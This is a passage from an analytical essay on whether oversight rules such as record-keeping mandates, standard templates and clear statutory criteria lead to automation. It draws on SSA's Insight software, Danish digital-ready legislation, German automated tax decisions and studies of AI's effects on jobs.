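At most hearing offices, the judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge edits and signs it. The writer starts from a template that sets out the findings in the order of the five steps. In 2015, Glaze, then an SSA attorney interested in computer science, proposed that software check the result.

Insight first extracts the findings and reasons from the text of a decision. It then retrieves facts about the claimant, such as date of birth, from SSA's case system. It uses written rules and machine learning to check for about 30 kinds of problem, and alerts the user with a link to the relevant policy. For example, a draft might cite the rule for someone aged 50 to 54 when the claimant is 55. For someone with Campbell's education and work history who can do light work, that mistake would turn an award into a denial.

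Appeals Council staff have used Insight since 2017 to examine decisions judges have already issued. Hearing offices use it on drafts, so writers can correct problems before the claimant receives the decision. Insight doesn't decide any part of a claim or recommend a remedy, and users see an on-screen reminder that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis.

Glaze and colleagues call the earlier reforms essential to Insight. The case system supplied facts against which to check each draft and helped developers find old decisions to use as training examples. The templates made it much easier for a program to locate each finding. The Council's data on errors gave developers a standard for the alerts and helped SSA clarify policies that staff had been applying inconsistently. Even allowing for their stake in the project, this is unusually direct evidence that records and standards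 made for oversight can help to automate work, although the work here was mainly checking, which was the overseers' job.

A developer using a modern language model might not need the templates, but would still need the claimant's real date of birth and a clear definition of an error.

### Faster for reviewers, slower for writers

The best independent evidence about Insight is *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every Appeals Council analyst could use the software. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. Their superiors returned 12.6 percent of their cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5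 percent of the other analysts' cases.

These differences may exaggerate Insight's effect, because analysts chose whether to use it and more careful analysts may have been more likely to do so. A higher error count could also include false alarms, although another internal study found that two types of alert were each right more than 86 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many errors Insight missed.

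The evidence from hearing offices is much weaker. SSA required decision writers to use Insight for fully favorable decisions, and had spent more than $3.4 million on the software by the time of the audit. It hoped better drafts would reduce remands, but hadn't collected the data to check whether they did. SSA told the auditors that Insight couldn't guarantee fewer remands because remands depend on many factors.

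The auditors also surveyed staff, and 274 of those who replied had used Insight. About 74 percent found it useful, but 20 percent said its alerts weren't accurate. Its effect on their speed depended on where they worked:

| | Appeals Council staff | Hearing office staff |
|---|---|---|
| Insight made their work faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
| Insight made their work slower | 15 | 16 |
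| Other answers | 48 | 15 |

The difference makes sense because an analyst whose job is to find errors saves time when software points them out, while a writer gets most of the alerts after finishing a draft and may then have to rewrite part of it, as one user complained. Another user had found legal errors that Insight missed, and some users thought its alerts had little to do with what mattered in a case.

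SSA replied that accuracy was a priority and that it would keep studying the alerts and explain their meaning more clearly. It also agreed to have its policy office review them, which the office hadn't done before the launch. The judges' union seems to have made no public statement about Insight. The survey went to judges, analysts and writers, but the published results don't show each group's answers separately.

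### The same file before two judges

Insight was in use throughout the hearing system by the end of 2018, but judges still differ widely in how often they award benefits. In the year to September 2023, the busiest 1,062 judges awarded benefits in an average of 57 percent of their decisions, according to the inspector general's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Individual rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent, compared with 9 to 100 percent in 2010. The number of judges with rates above 70 percent fell by two-thirds over the same period. But SSA introduced many other controls during that time, some of them after a fraud scheme involving a judge (*Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme*, 2020), so little of that drop can be attributed to Insight.

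Staff told the inspector general that approval rates vary partly because some areas have better medical care or more physically demanding jobs. Those factors can't explain much of the difference between judges in the same office, who generally receive cases in rotation. One office had a judge who approved 91 percent of claims and another who approved 21 percent. If all its judges decided alike and each made 200 decisions, chance would almost never move a judge's approval rate more than about 11 points from an average of 57 percent.

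Suppose the baker's back gets so bad that she applies for disability benefits. One judge believes her account of the pain and limits her to sedentary work. Another trusts a doctor who says she can lift 20 pounds. Each writes a decision that covers all five steps, cites the right rules and gives reasons based on the file. Only one of the decisions gives her benefits, but Insight might not flag a problem in either.

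The Appeals Council's human reviewers face a similar limit, because they ask whether the evidence was sufficient to support a decision, and the same evidence can be sufficient to support opposite decisions. For most of the 24 judges with extreme rates, the Council agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed. The inspector general took this as a sign that the judges' decisions were generally accurate, but it is better evidence that they were defensible. SSA had also carried out focused reviews of 12 of these judges and identified problems such as findings without enough evidence. Insight therefore automated part of the check on whether a decision follows policy and is internally consistent, but neither it nor the Council's data showed which judge was right about the baker's back.

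Judges have a principled reason to resist more uniformity. The law protects them from pressure to decide a particular percentage of cases in a particular way, and 12 of the 27 judges and other staff the inspector general interviewed said judges can read the same evidence differently. SSA's managers can consult more than 100 reports on how hearings are going, including each judge's approval rate. A judge who knows managers can see that rate may feel pressure even if nobody mentions a target. SSA says its reviews are meant to make decisions accurate and legally sound, and the inspector general agrees that a high or low rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is making mistakes.

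### Fewer staff and more software

SSA had shed 7,000 jobs across the whole agency by October 2026, according to *SSA sheds 7,000 jobs as court rejects disability access challenge* (Santiago, 2026). There is no good evidence that AI replaced those workers.

The number of judges had begun to fall much earlier. It dropped by 25 percent between 2018 and 2022, while the number of decisions fell by nearly half, according to *Inspector General's Report on Administrative Law Judges* (2023) by NOSSCR, which represents the lawyers and others who help claimants. The average judge was thus deciding roughly 30 percent fewer cases, whereas we would expect more cases per judge if software had let fewer judges do the same work.

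Output has since recovered. SSA's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that judges were completing nearly 20 percent more cases. The average hearing case took 265 days, the shortest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. The commissioner credited "smarter technology" among other things, and SSA hasn't published figures that separate their effects. Ordinary video calls may have helped as much as AI, since more than 90 percent of hearings are now virtual. SSA even plans to close the centers it opened in 2007 for judges who heard cases by video, according to *National Hearing Centers To Close* (2026).

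SSA is also extending automated checking to the state agencies that make the first decision. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project to flag possible problems in examiners' reasoning and give them feedback as they work. Medical records are also becoming easier for software to use. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, an SSA official told Robles (2026) that a health data network can now deliver complete, structured records within seconds or minutes. Structured records help examiners decide faster, but they would also suit a program that made the decision itself.

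In August SSA asked companies and other outsiders for advice on using AI agents across its programs. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) asks, among other things, how to balance speed with accountability and public trust. It doesn't propose letting agents decide claims.

### From checking decisions to making them

SSA has come closer to automating decisions when it looks for claims likely to succeed. Its Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive model to find applicants whose impairments usually qualify, so they can get an award without waiting for a hearing. Another model identified pending cases likely to end in an award, and staff generally worked on those first. The model overestimated how many would succeed, but officials still found it useful for ordering the queue. SSA hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing them. At the time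 Glaze and colleagues wrote, human staff made every decision on the merits of a claim.

Glaze and colleagues suggest that this may change. Once software has helped people decide more consistently for a while, they write, agencies may have past decisions good enough to train a responsible AI to make decisions itself. Insight is already adding to that material. According to SSA's catalog of public data, the software creates "a wealth of previously unavailable structured data" from the text of decisions (Social Security Administration (2025)). This is the "codifier's curse" that Catalini and colleagues describe, although judges haven't yet lost their role. The National Academy of Social Insurance has urged SSA to preserve human decision-making, according to the Digital Government Hub (2025).

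The judges' disagreements are a more immediate obstacle. A model trained on every decision would learn to decide roughly as the average judge does, which would at least treat similar claimants alike. But its decisions could be consistent and still wrong, and SSA has no simple way to find out later whether a denial was right. The law asks whether a person could do work that exists somewhere in the country, even if nobody would hire them. If the baker loses her case and never works again, that doesn't prove she was unable to work. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but SSA would have little besides the judges' own opinions to correct the model with.

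## Denmark and Germany: laws that allow automation where officials have no discretion

SSA wrote its disability grid to make decisions more uniform, and built software to check those decisions decades later. Since 2018, by contrast, Danish ministries have had to assess whether a computer could apply a new law before they send the bill to parliament. Germany's general rule permits full automation only where officials have no discretion, so a law that takes away their discretion removes a legal obstacle to replacing them.

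### The Danish agreement of 2018

In January 2018 all parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital by default" from July 1. In the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, they blamed exceptions and vague concepts for confusing citizens, slowing decisions and making several public IT projects late and much more expensive. The agency's *Digitisation-ready legislation* states the aim more directly, as simplifying laws "in order to promote automated digital case processing".

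The agreement has seven principles. Laws should have simple, clear rules, support digital communication and allow automated decisions. Agencies should share concepts and data, keep the data secure, use existing public IT systems, and be able to check citizens' claims against public registers to prevent fraud and errors. Most of these principles make citizens more legible to the state. Clear rules also help courts and auditors see what the state is doing, but the parties put more weight on efficiency and service.

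A ministry that drafts a bill must state in the explanatory notes whether the bill follows the principles, and justify any departure. It must also describe the effects on citizens, data protection, IT systems and the organization of the work. A central unit screens the bills and advises the ministries. The assessment is still mandatory, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Digital-ready legislation*.

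The parties agreed to use objective rules only where a decision needs no professional judgment. They hoped this would give specialists more time for difficult cases, such as those about a child's welfare. But the procedure favors objective rules. In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (2024), Michael Gøtze, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, points out that the explanatory notes need not mention that parliament has decided against a discretionary rule. He concludes that the objective rule then looks like the only option. A ministry that wants to keep discretion, by contrast, may have to defend it.

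### Turning judgment into a number

The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) gives "more than 250 calendar days per year" as an example of an objective criterion. A program can check this, whereas officials may have to interpret "majority of the year".

The two phrases don't mean the same thing, because 183 days is a majority of the year. Suppose a Danish baker can get a subsidy if her shop is open for the majority of the year, and she opens it on 200 days. She qualifies under the first wording but not under the second. The ministry could have written "at least 183 days", which a computer can check just as easily. Automation requires a number, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice can take a benefit away from people who used to get it.

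The agency suggests that ministries find suitable criteria by studying how officials have decided past cases. If officials nearly always treat certain facts as decisive, the ministry can write those facts into the law and keep discretion for a "residual group" of other cases. Training a model on old files is similar, except that the ministry's method produces a rule everyone can read.

The agency offers a 2015 bill on debts to public authorities as a model. The bill let the tax authority use set-off without first hearing the debtor or assessing their finances. In set-off, the authority keeps money it owes someone, such as a refund, to pay off that person's public debt. A computer can then make the decision from little more than records of the debt and the payment due. People who object can use a fast-track procedure afterward.

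In 2012 the authority made almost 900,000 set-offs, worth about 6.2 billion kroner. A tax tribunal decided 132 complaints that year and upheld four, wholly or partly. The bill's drafters used these figures to argue that hearing every debtor would be a lot of work for little benefit. But the complaint figures leave out anyone who didn't know how to complain or gave up before reaching the tribunal. And if the law doesn't require the authority to consider a debtor's finances, a woman who needed her refund for the rent would probably lose her complaint. A low number of successful complaints therefore can't show that few people suffered hardship.

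A later law on low-emission zones replaced a question that someone had to investigate with an entry in a register. Police used to look for stickers on windshields, but cameras now read license plates and a computer looks up the vehicle's age and whether it has a particulate filter. The camera can't establish who was driving, so the law makes the owner responsible unless the driver accepts responsibility. An owner who lent a van to a friend may therefore have to pay if the friend won't admit to driving it. Enforcement became almost fully automatic, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021).

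### How far the Danish reform has gone

In the first two parliamentary sessions under the agreement, the central unit commented on 218 of 519 bills. It later compared drafts with final bills and found that ministries had adopted all its recommendations in more than a third of cases and none in about a quarter. Ministries have done much less about older laws. Of the senior officials interviewed for the evaluation, 63 percent said they had not systematically assessed their existing legislation at all, although, judging by the percentages, probably only about eight people answered.

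Half of the interest groups and researchers surveyed thought the effort had helped, at least to some extent, to protect citizens' legal rights as the public sector became more digital. A third thought it had helped little or not at all. The agency that runs the program collected these opinions, and they can't show whether decisions became more accurate or how many tasks computers took over from officials.

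Gøtze accepts that clear rules promote equal treatment and efficiency, but worries that they leave less room for individual circumstances. Officials with discretion can adjust to a problem nobody foresaw, whereas parliament has to amend the law if a fixed threshold turns out to be unfair. Gøtze thinks ministries should sometimes limit discretion, but that maximizing automation shouldn't be their main reason for doing so.

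Property tax is Gøtze's stronger example of lost rights. In 2018 the agency described how the tax ministry was developing a new valuation law together with the data and software. The first computer-generated valuations went out in September 2023, and Gøtze reports that a vast number were obviously wrong. These valuations were preliminary but could still affect the owner's tax, and the law gave owners no right to complain until they received a final valuation. The valuation agency could reopen cases on its own initiative, but this protects owners less than a right to appeal would.

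So the law made automation easier by reducing oversight, much as the Dutch legislature did when it took judges out of ordinary speeding cases. But this case isn't a clean test of digital-ready legislation, because a house's market value is an estimate, and a clearly worded statute doesn't make the estimate accurate.

In 2023, several Danish parties agreed to examine whether the scheme should give more weight to how bills affect citizens and businesses, according to a minister's answer to the Danish parliament.

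### Section 35a in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), according to Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. The section took effect on January 1, 2017, as part of a reform of tax procedure, according to Ludwigs and Velling.

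A law that says officials "may" reduce a fee for someone who meets the conditions gives them discretion. Officials have a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to their judgment of whether a condition is met, as with an examiner who grades an essay. A vague word in a statute doesn't by itself create such a margin, because German courts usually decide for themselves what the word means. Section 35a therefore doesn't rule out automation just because a programmer would find the law unclear.

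Nor does it restrict partial automation. Software can collect the facts and draft the decision if an official then makes it.

*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a single-sentence provision on the fee that funds public broadcasting, lets the regional broadcaster issue notices fully automatically. It repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

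### Automated tax assessments

Germany's Fiscal Code has its own rules for automated tax assessment. According to the finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a state in southwestern Germany, a tax office may assess tax automatically from the information it holds and the taxpayer's statements, but only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026). The ministry cites sections 88(5) and 155(4) of the Code, among other provisions. A risk management system checks each return for reasons to involve an official and passes on the cases it selects.

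State legislators had questioned the ministry because the finance minister had reportedly said that AI was processing 18 percent of income tax returns. The ministry replied that 18 percent of cases in 2025 had been processed without an official, but that AI had processed none of them.

The federal government gave national figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025):

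| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax cases handled fully automatically | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Income tax returns filed electronically | 76.6% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| Tax office staff (full-time equivalents) | 97,603 | 97,350 | 96,901 |

Officials still handled five out of six cases in 2024, seven years after the law began to allow full automation. Most returns already reached the tax office in a standard electronic format, so a lack of legible data can't be the whole explanation. Discretion probably isn't the whole explanation either, since income tax law mostly tells officials what to charge. Checking whether a taxpayer's statements are true is often harder than applying the law. For example, a program can deduct the cost of a baker's new oven, but someone may have to find out whether she bought it for her shop or her home kitchen.

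Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen) explains in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025) that the legislature wanted automatic processing because staff were becoming scarce. This supports the rival account that cost and volume drive automation. Staffing in tax offices fell by less than 1 percent between 2022 and 2024, and nearly 6,900 posts were vacant in 2024. The number of IT staff in the states' tax administrations grew by 41 percent between 2015 and 2024.

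Automation may also have helped taxpayers. In Baden-Württemberg the automated share rose from 12.6 to 15.9 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the average processing time for income tax fell from 62 to 50 days, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from automation.

### What happens when a reform removes discretion

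Suppose a German town charges a baker €600 a year for a market stall. Under the law, the town "may reduce the fee in cases of hardship". This gives officials discretion, so section 35a rules out a fully automated decision.

Auditors then find that some officials grant reductions freely and others hardly ever do. To ensure equal treatment, the legislature rewrites the law so that anyone with an income below €20,000 pays half. An auditor can now check each decision against a tax record. Removing the officials' discretion also makes the decisions easier to automate, even if nobody involved had that in mind.

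The town still can't fully automate the decision, because no legal provision permits it. An official has to issue each notice, although software can do nearly all the work beforehand. Requiring such a provision lets lawmakers consider separately whether they want a machine to decide. Without that requirement, every reform that replaced discretion with a fixed rule would also allow full automation.

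This second barrier is weaker than the first in practice. Restoring discretion would mean reopening the question of who deserves a reduction, while granting permission takes one sentence of law, as it did for broadcasting fees. It is also hard to argue that the town should keep paying officials only to confirm what the software has calculated. The barrier may be even lower in Denmark. According to the agency's guidance, where national law can authorize automatic decisions, it is enough to announce them in a bill's explanatory notes, provided that citizens have suitable safeguards, such as an appeal to a person.

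A legislature could also change the first condition by passing a special law that lets a program handle ordinary cases under a discretionary rule and leaves unusual ones to officials. Under the tax provision, the test is already whether a case gives an official a reason to step in, which is more flexible than whether the official has any discretion.

In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder, 2025), Germany's federal government and states agreed to reduce staffing needs considerably. They also aim to abolish at least half of all documentation duties, so they evidently don't expect a smaller administration to need more paperwork. A bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act was due to reach the federal cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026). One planned change concerns deemed approval, under which a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its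 deadline, without an official or a machine having to decide anything.

### The case for clear rules

Clear rules have advantages even if officials apply them by hand. A fixed scale would have protected the Dutch student whose grant was smaller because she could sew. DANSK IT, a Danish association for IT professionals, argues that discretion makes decisions depend partly on chance, so citizens can't tell in advance what they will get. The association's members may gain from more automation, but the baker would also benefit from knowing her stall fee before she rents the stall.

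Clear rules can also help benefits reach people who would never have applied. BMDS, the German digital ministry, describes plans to pay child benefit without an application. A parent who doesn't apply because she finds forms difficult would gain more from this than from a sympathetic official, since she would never meet the official.

Removing discretion makes errors easier to appeal but prevents people from appealing on grounds of hardship. If the town miscalculates the baker's income, she can point to the correct figure, and a court can check it in minutes. But if she earned €21,000 and spent €5,000 on medical treatment, she has no grounds for appeal, whereas under the old law she could have asked an official to treat this as hardship and might have won.

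The Danish idea of a residual group could preserve both advantages if the authority reliably notices which cases are unusual. According to a parliamentary question in Folketinget, the think tank Justitia asked the Danish government in 2018 to make this the authorities' responsibility instead of leaving citizens to identify themselves as exceptions. A program that receives only an income figure would have difficulty meeting that standard. To send the baker's case to an official, it would need her medical bills, or at least a form where she could mention them.

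## Did oversight cause the automation? The cases compared

The Danish parties said they wanted laws that a computer could apply. In most of the other cases, overseers wanted something else, such as fairer loans or accurate bills, and automation came before, after or alongside their rules.

| Case | Mandate | What it made visible | Did the machine use the mandated records? | Delay before automation | Human workers | Strongest rival explanation |
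|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974), Regulation B | Whether lenders treated applicants consistently | No, mainly lenders' own repayment records | None: scoring came first | Loan officers lost discretion; effect on jobs unclear | Scoring made small loans cheaper to process |
| Stock trading | Order audit trail (1998), Rule 611 (2005) | How firms handled orders (audit trail only) | No, it used public quotations | None on Nasdaq; 16 months at the NYSE after Rule 611 | Computers took over most floor trading | Faster electronic competitors |
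| Money-laundering checks | Bank Secrecy Act (1970) and later additions | Customers' identities and suspicious transactions | Partly | About 30 years for alert software | Staff numbers probably rose | Too many transactions for people to watch |
| Medical notes and billing | Documentation guidelines (1995, 1997), HITECH Act (2009) | What doctors did and billed for | Coding software yes, AI scribes mostly no | Over 20 years for AI scribes | Human scribes are losing work; doctors still diagnose | Better speech and language software |
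| Insurance approvals | State laws on physician review, federal rule of 2024 | Reasons for denials and how common they are | No, PxDx used ordinary billing codes | None: PxDx came before the federal rule | Doctors still sign medical denials | Insurers save money |
| Disability claims | Grid (1978), Appeals Council error data (mid-2000s) | The findings behind decisions, and common errors | Yes | Nearly 40 years from the grid, about 10 from the error data | Judges still decide | Too many cases for the staff |
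| Denmark and Germany | Danish agreement (2018), German section 35a and tax rules (2017) | Mostly citizens' circumstances, to the state | Yes, registers and tax returns | Automation was an aim from the start | German tax staff fell by less than 1% from 2022 to 2024 | Staff shortages and cost |

### What the order of events and the data show

Stores were buying credit scorecards in 1960, before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Nasdaq stocks were trading on electronic markets years before Rule 611, and Cigna built PxDx long before the federal rule on electronic requests. These mandates can't have started the automation, but they could have sped it up, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act probably did.

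The long delays elsewhere also count against the strong claim. Doctors had followed Medicare's documentation guidelines for a quarter of a century before AI scribes became common. If the notes had been enough, automation would have come sooner, but it also required software that could turn a conversation into a usable note. The mandate could still have contributed, because records can pile up for decades and become valuable once someone writes a program that can use them.

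The cases differ more clearly in where the software's data came from. SSA's developers relied on the agency's decision templates and error data to build Insight, and medical coding software learned from codes that insurers had required. By contrast, a lender would keep repayment records even without oversight, and no regulator asked doctors to record their conversations with patients.

Even in the two strongest cases, the people who wanted the records also had reasons to want cheaper processing. Insurers were paying the bills, and the Appeals Council had a backlog and too few staff. The same office may want both to check decisions and to get through them faster, so it is hard to tell whether the automation was caused by oversight or by scale and cost.

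The remaining test is to compare regulated work with similar unregulated work. Of the seven cases, only the HITECH Act has a reasonable comparison group, and the study that used it measured electronic records rather than automation.

### A mandate with a comparison group

A rule for American brokers provides a better test. In 2011 the brokerage MF Global failed, exposing problems in how it kept its customers' assets. Amendments that took effect in 2014 required "carrying" brokers, which hold customers' money and securities themselves, to report on their internal controls. They had to be able to show at any moment that they had enough capital and kept customers' assets separate from their own. Brokers that pass those assets to another firm didn't have to report on their controls.

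*RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, compares the two groups from 2010 to 2017. After the amendments, carrying brokers were 16 percent more likely to install enterprise resource planning (ERP) software for the first time. This software brings a firm's finances, reporting and operations into one system and replaces some manual work. Carrying brokers also used 19 percent more servers, and their IT budgets grew by 24 percent. ERP adoption had followed parallel trends in the two groups before the amendments, so the amendments probably caused most of the difference.

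The brokers' next purchases resemble the earlier example of a record-keeping mandate for loans. Once carrying brokers had paid for the new systems, they were more likely to add software that the rule didn't require, such as tools for managing communications and customer relationships. These tools need good data, which the brokers now had. A mandate can therefore encourage firms to buy software for work it doesn't cover.

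The burden fell mainly on smaller firms. Their IT budgets rose by nearly 29 percent, while the increase at the largest firms was small and statistically insignificant. Acquisitions also increased, which may have encouraged automation indirectly, because larger firms can spread the cost of a machine over more cases.

These results are good evidence that an oversight rule can cause firms to adopt software, but they don't establish that the software took over anyone's job. Technology-focused compliance jobs grew as a share of employment, while the share of traditional compliance jobs didn't change significantly. Evidence that traces a mandate through to displaced workers seems scarce.

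In the corporate bond market, by contrast, a reporting mandate seems to have eliminated jobs without machines taking them over. From 2002, American bond dealers had to report their trades to a system called TRACE, which made the prices public. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* reports that investors then paid smaller spreads, while dealers' employment and pay fell. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) used the staggered introduction of TRACE as a natural experiment and found that dealers became less profitable but also took on less risk.

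Transparency may have led to automation later by lowering profits. Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy, argues that transparency has made it harder to earn a good margin on each trade, so the same number of traders or fewer must handle more orders. It gives equal weight to investors' expectation of nearly instant prices. Electronic trading spread more slowly in American corporate bonds than in other kinds of asset, so TRACE did not lead quickly to automation.

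The stock market's order audit trail had much less effect on dealers' business than TRACE did, probably because only regulators could see it. TRACE showed customers the prices others had paid, which they could use to bargain.

### Four kinds of mandate

Rules that directly reward automation, such as Rule 611 and the Danish agreement, are most closely linked to it. But they are little evidence of whether legibility leads to automation.

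Among mandates meant for oversight, those that standardize inputs come closest to causing automation. Developers used billing codes and decision templates directly, and a program can apply the disability grid without any training. But a standard form helps automate only the part of the job it covers. Judges using the grid still had to work out how much a claimant could lift. In Germany, officials still handle most income tax cases, although most returns arrive electronically.

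A mandate that penalizes discretion makes people riskier to employ, though it gives programmers no data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the OCC's warnings about overrides both did this. Whether such a mandate leads to automation depends on whether a suitable automated substitute is already for sale. Lenders in the 1970s could buy a scorecard. Banks that feared criticism for missing a money launderer had no substitute for their investigators, so they filed more reports and wrote longer explanations.

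Mandates that only create records have the weakest link to automation, and they often create jobs first. Banks needed analysts to document suspicious transactions, and hospitals hired scribes and documentation specialists. The rule for carrying brokers is a partial exception, perhaps because it required up-to-the-minute proof that staff could hardly have produced by hand.

This ranking is based mostly on cases from a time when software needed fixed fields and explicit rules. If language models can learn from written explanations as well as from forms, record-keeping mandates could matter more than they did in these cases.

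### From routine tasks to codified knowledge

In an influential 2003 paper, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and assist people in nonroutine problem-solving and communication. They classed a clerk's calculations as routine and a doctor's diagnosis as nonroutine. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that work shifted away from routine tasks, especially in industries that were computerizing quickly.

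If they were right, overseers encourage automation when they make a task more routine, for instance by replacing a test of "cases of hardship" with an income limit. But the theory applies to any routine task, whatever made it routine. A company that writes a detailed manual to train new staff faster makes the work just as routine as a regulator would.

The boundary has since moved. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) notes that machines can do even some nonroutine tasks if these are simple or structured. Catalini and colleagues think the important divide is now between measurable and unmeasurable work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes language models as working from codified human output, including procedures, corrected drafts and logged decisions. Auditors ask for much the same material, so we might expect AI to affect heavily documented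 jobs first.

Employment data give this idea limited support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

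Brynjolfsson and colleagues also rated how much each occupation relies on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, but the link was not statistically significant after they controlled for each occupation's share of college graduates. They describe the evidence as suggestive and not causal.

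Wages moved in a similar direction. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares the occupations most and least exposed to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the most exposed occupations, the extra pay associated with a year of schooling fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed. Another year of experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable late in one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI has made codified knowledge less scarce, while some older workers' experience is tied to methods that AI has made obsolete.

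Both studies measure codified knowledge largely through education, which is a poor guide to how much oversight a job gets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count required schooling and subjects such as mathematics and law. A physicist would probably score high on that measure even if no outsider audited the calculations, while a bank clerk who follows a thick compliance manual might score low. So we can't tell from these studies whether documentation for overseers puts a job at greater risk.

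### Work that AI can learn to do

Another approach is to ask which jobs have results that a program can check. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from a government database of American occupations. The model scored each task from 1 to 10 on eight features that make reinforcement learning easier, such as whether a program can verify the result and simulate the setting. The researchers converted each task's average to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 7 became about 67. Tasks that require a body got zero.

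Credit checkers ranked eighth out of 894 occupations, with a score of 70.5, and insurance claims clerks ranked ninth, with 70.2. Regulators have spent decades standardizing both kinds of work. But order clerks scored 74.3 and travel agents 71.6, although their individual decisions face much less outside scrutiny. All four jobs involve large amounts of digital work with clear results, which may explain their scores better than oversight does.

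The index estimates where training is feasible but doesn't measure actual automation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) looks at actual use, based on how people configure AI agents on the software platform GitHub. It finds that agent use in an occupation depends more on whether current tools can handle its tasks than on its pay or education level. This supports technical capability as a rival explanation, although people who configure agents on GitHub aren't typical workers.

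AI may not have caused all of the recent changes in employment. Gan found that jobs that lean toward producing work were already growing more slowly before 2022. Most of that pattern disappears when Gan compares occupations within the same broad family, so it may reflect a long decline in certain kinds of office work. Gan also cites research in which AI's apparent effect on hiring shrank sharply once researchers accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their own data, the gap for young workers remained.

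### Automation without oversight, and oversight without automation

AI is changing customer service without much pressure from regulators. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since the release of ChatGPT, while older workers' employment has been fairly stable or grown. Companies record calls and save chat messages for their own purposes, such as training staff and settling complaints. These records give developers many examples of questions and answers.

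*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a formal model in which economic activity produces data, and the data both improve machines at tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. Machines could therefore spread through an industry that no regulator had ever overseen.

Translation is a more complicated example because the records made legislators visible but helped automate the work of translators. Around 1990, researchers at IBM trained an early statistical translation program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Parliament publishes its debates so that citizens can follow them, so public accountability helped supply the data. The same methods could then translate letters and manuals for companies where nobody audited the translators. A search for the effects of a mandate could easily miss this spillover, because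 it would look only at the institution that had to keep the records.

People still do some closely supervised jobs. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators follow strict procedures, and instruments record much of what happens. Both occupations score above the median in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, partly because the results are easy to verify and feedback is immediate. But a mistake could kill many people, and the law limits how far an operator can hand control to a machine. Oversight may make such work easier for a program to learn while making the program harder to deploy.

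Accounting may be a less dramatic example. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) examined how employers responded after revising their estimates of how much of tax advisers' and auditors' work software could do. The revisions had no significant effect on how many people they planned to hire or fire. Employers who came to expect more automation of auditing also expected higher revenue and profit. These were plans and expectations rather than outcomes, and AI has improved a great deal since the study.

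### The cases people remember

Oversight is neither necessary nor sufficient for automation, but mandates could still make automation more likely. Well-known cases are a poor way to find out, because historians are drawn to cases like credit scoring and electronic trading, where automation succeeded. Few people write about regulated offices that kept orderly records for decades and never automated anything.

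Suppose there are 100 kinds of closely supervised work and 100 kinds of lightly supervised work, and companies automate 30 of each. Oversight has made no difference. But a researcher who looks only for automated work that had been closely supervised will find 30 examples, each with a plausible story about how oversight records helped. The researcher would also need to count the 70 closely supervised kinds that people still do and the 30 lightly supervised kinds that companies automated.

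Engstrom describes a related problem in legal scholarship. Legal scholars keep returning to the same disasters, such as MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Engstrom wants researchers to examine a wider range of government tools, including ordinary ones. That would help here too, because it would include offices where record-keeping led to better records but not to automation.

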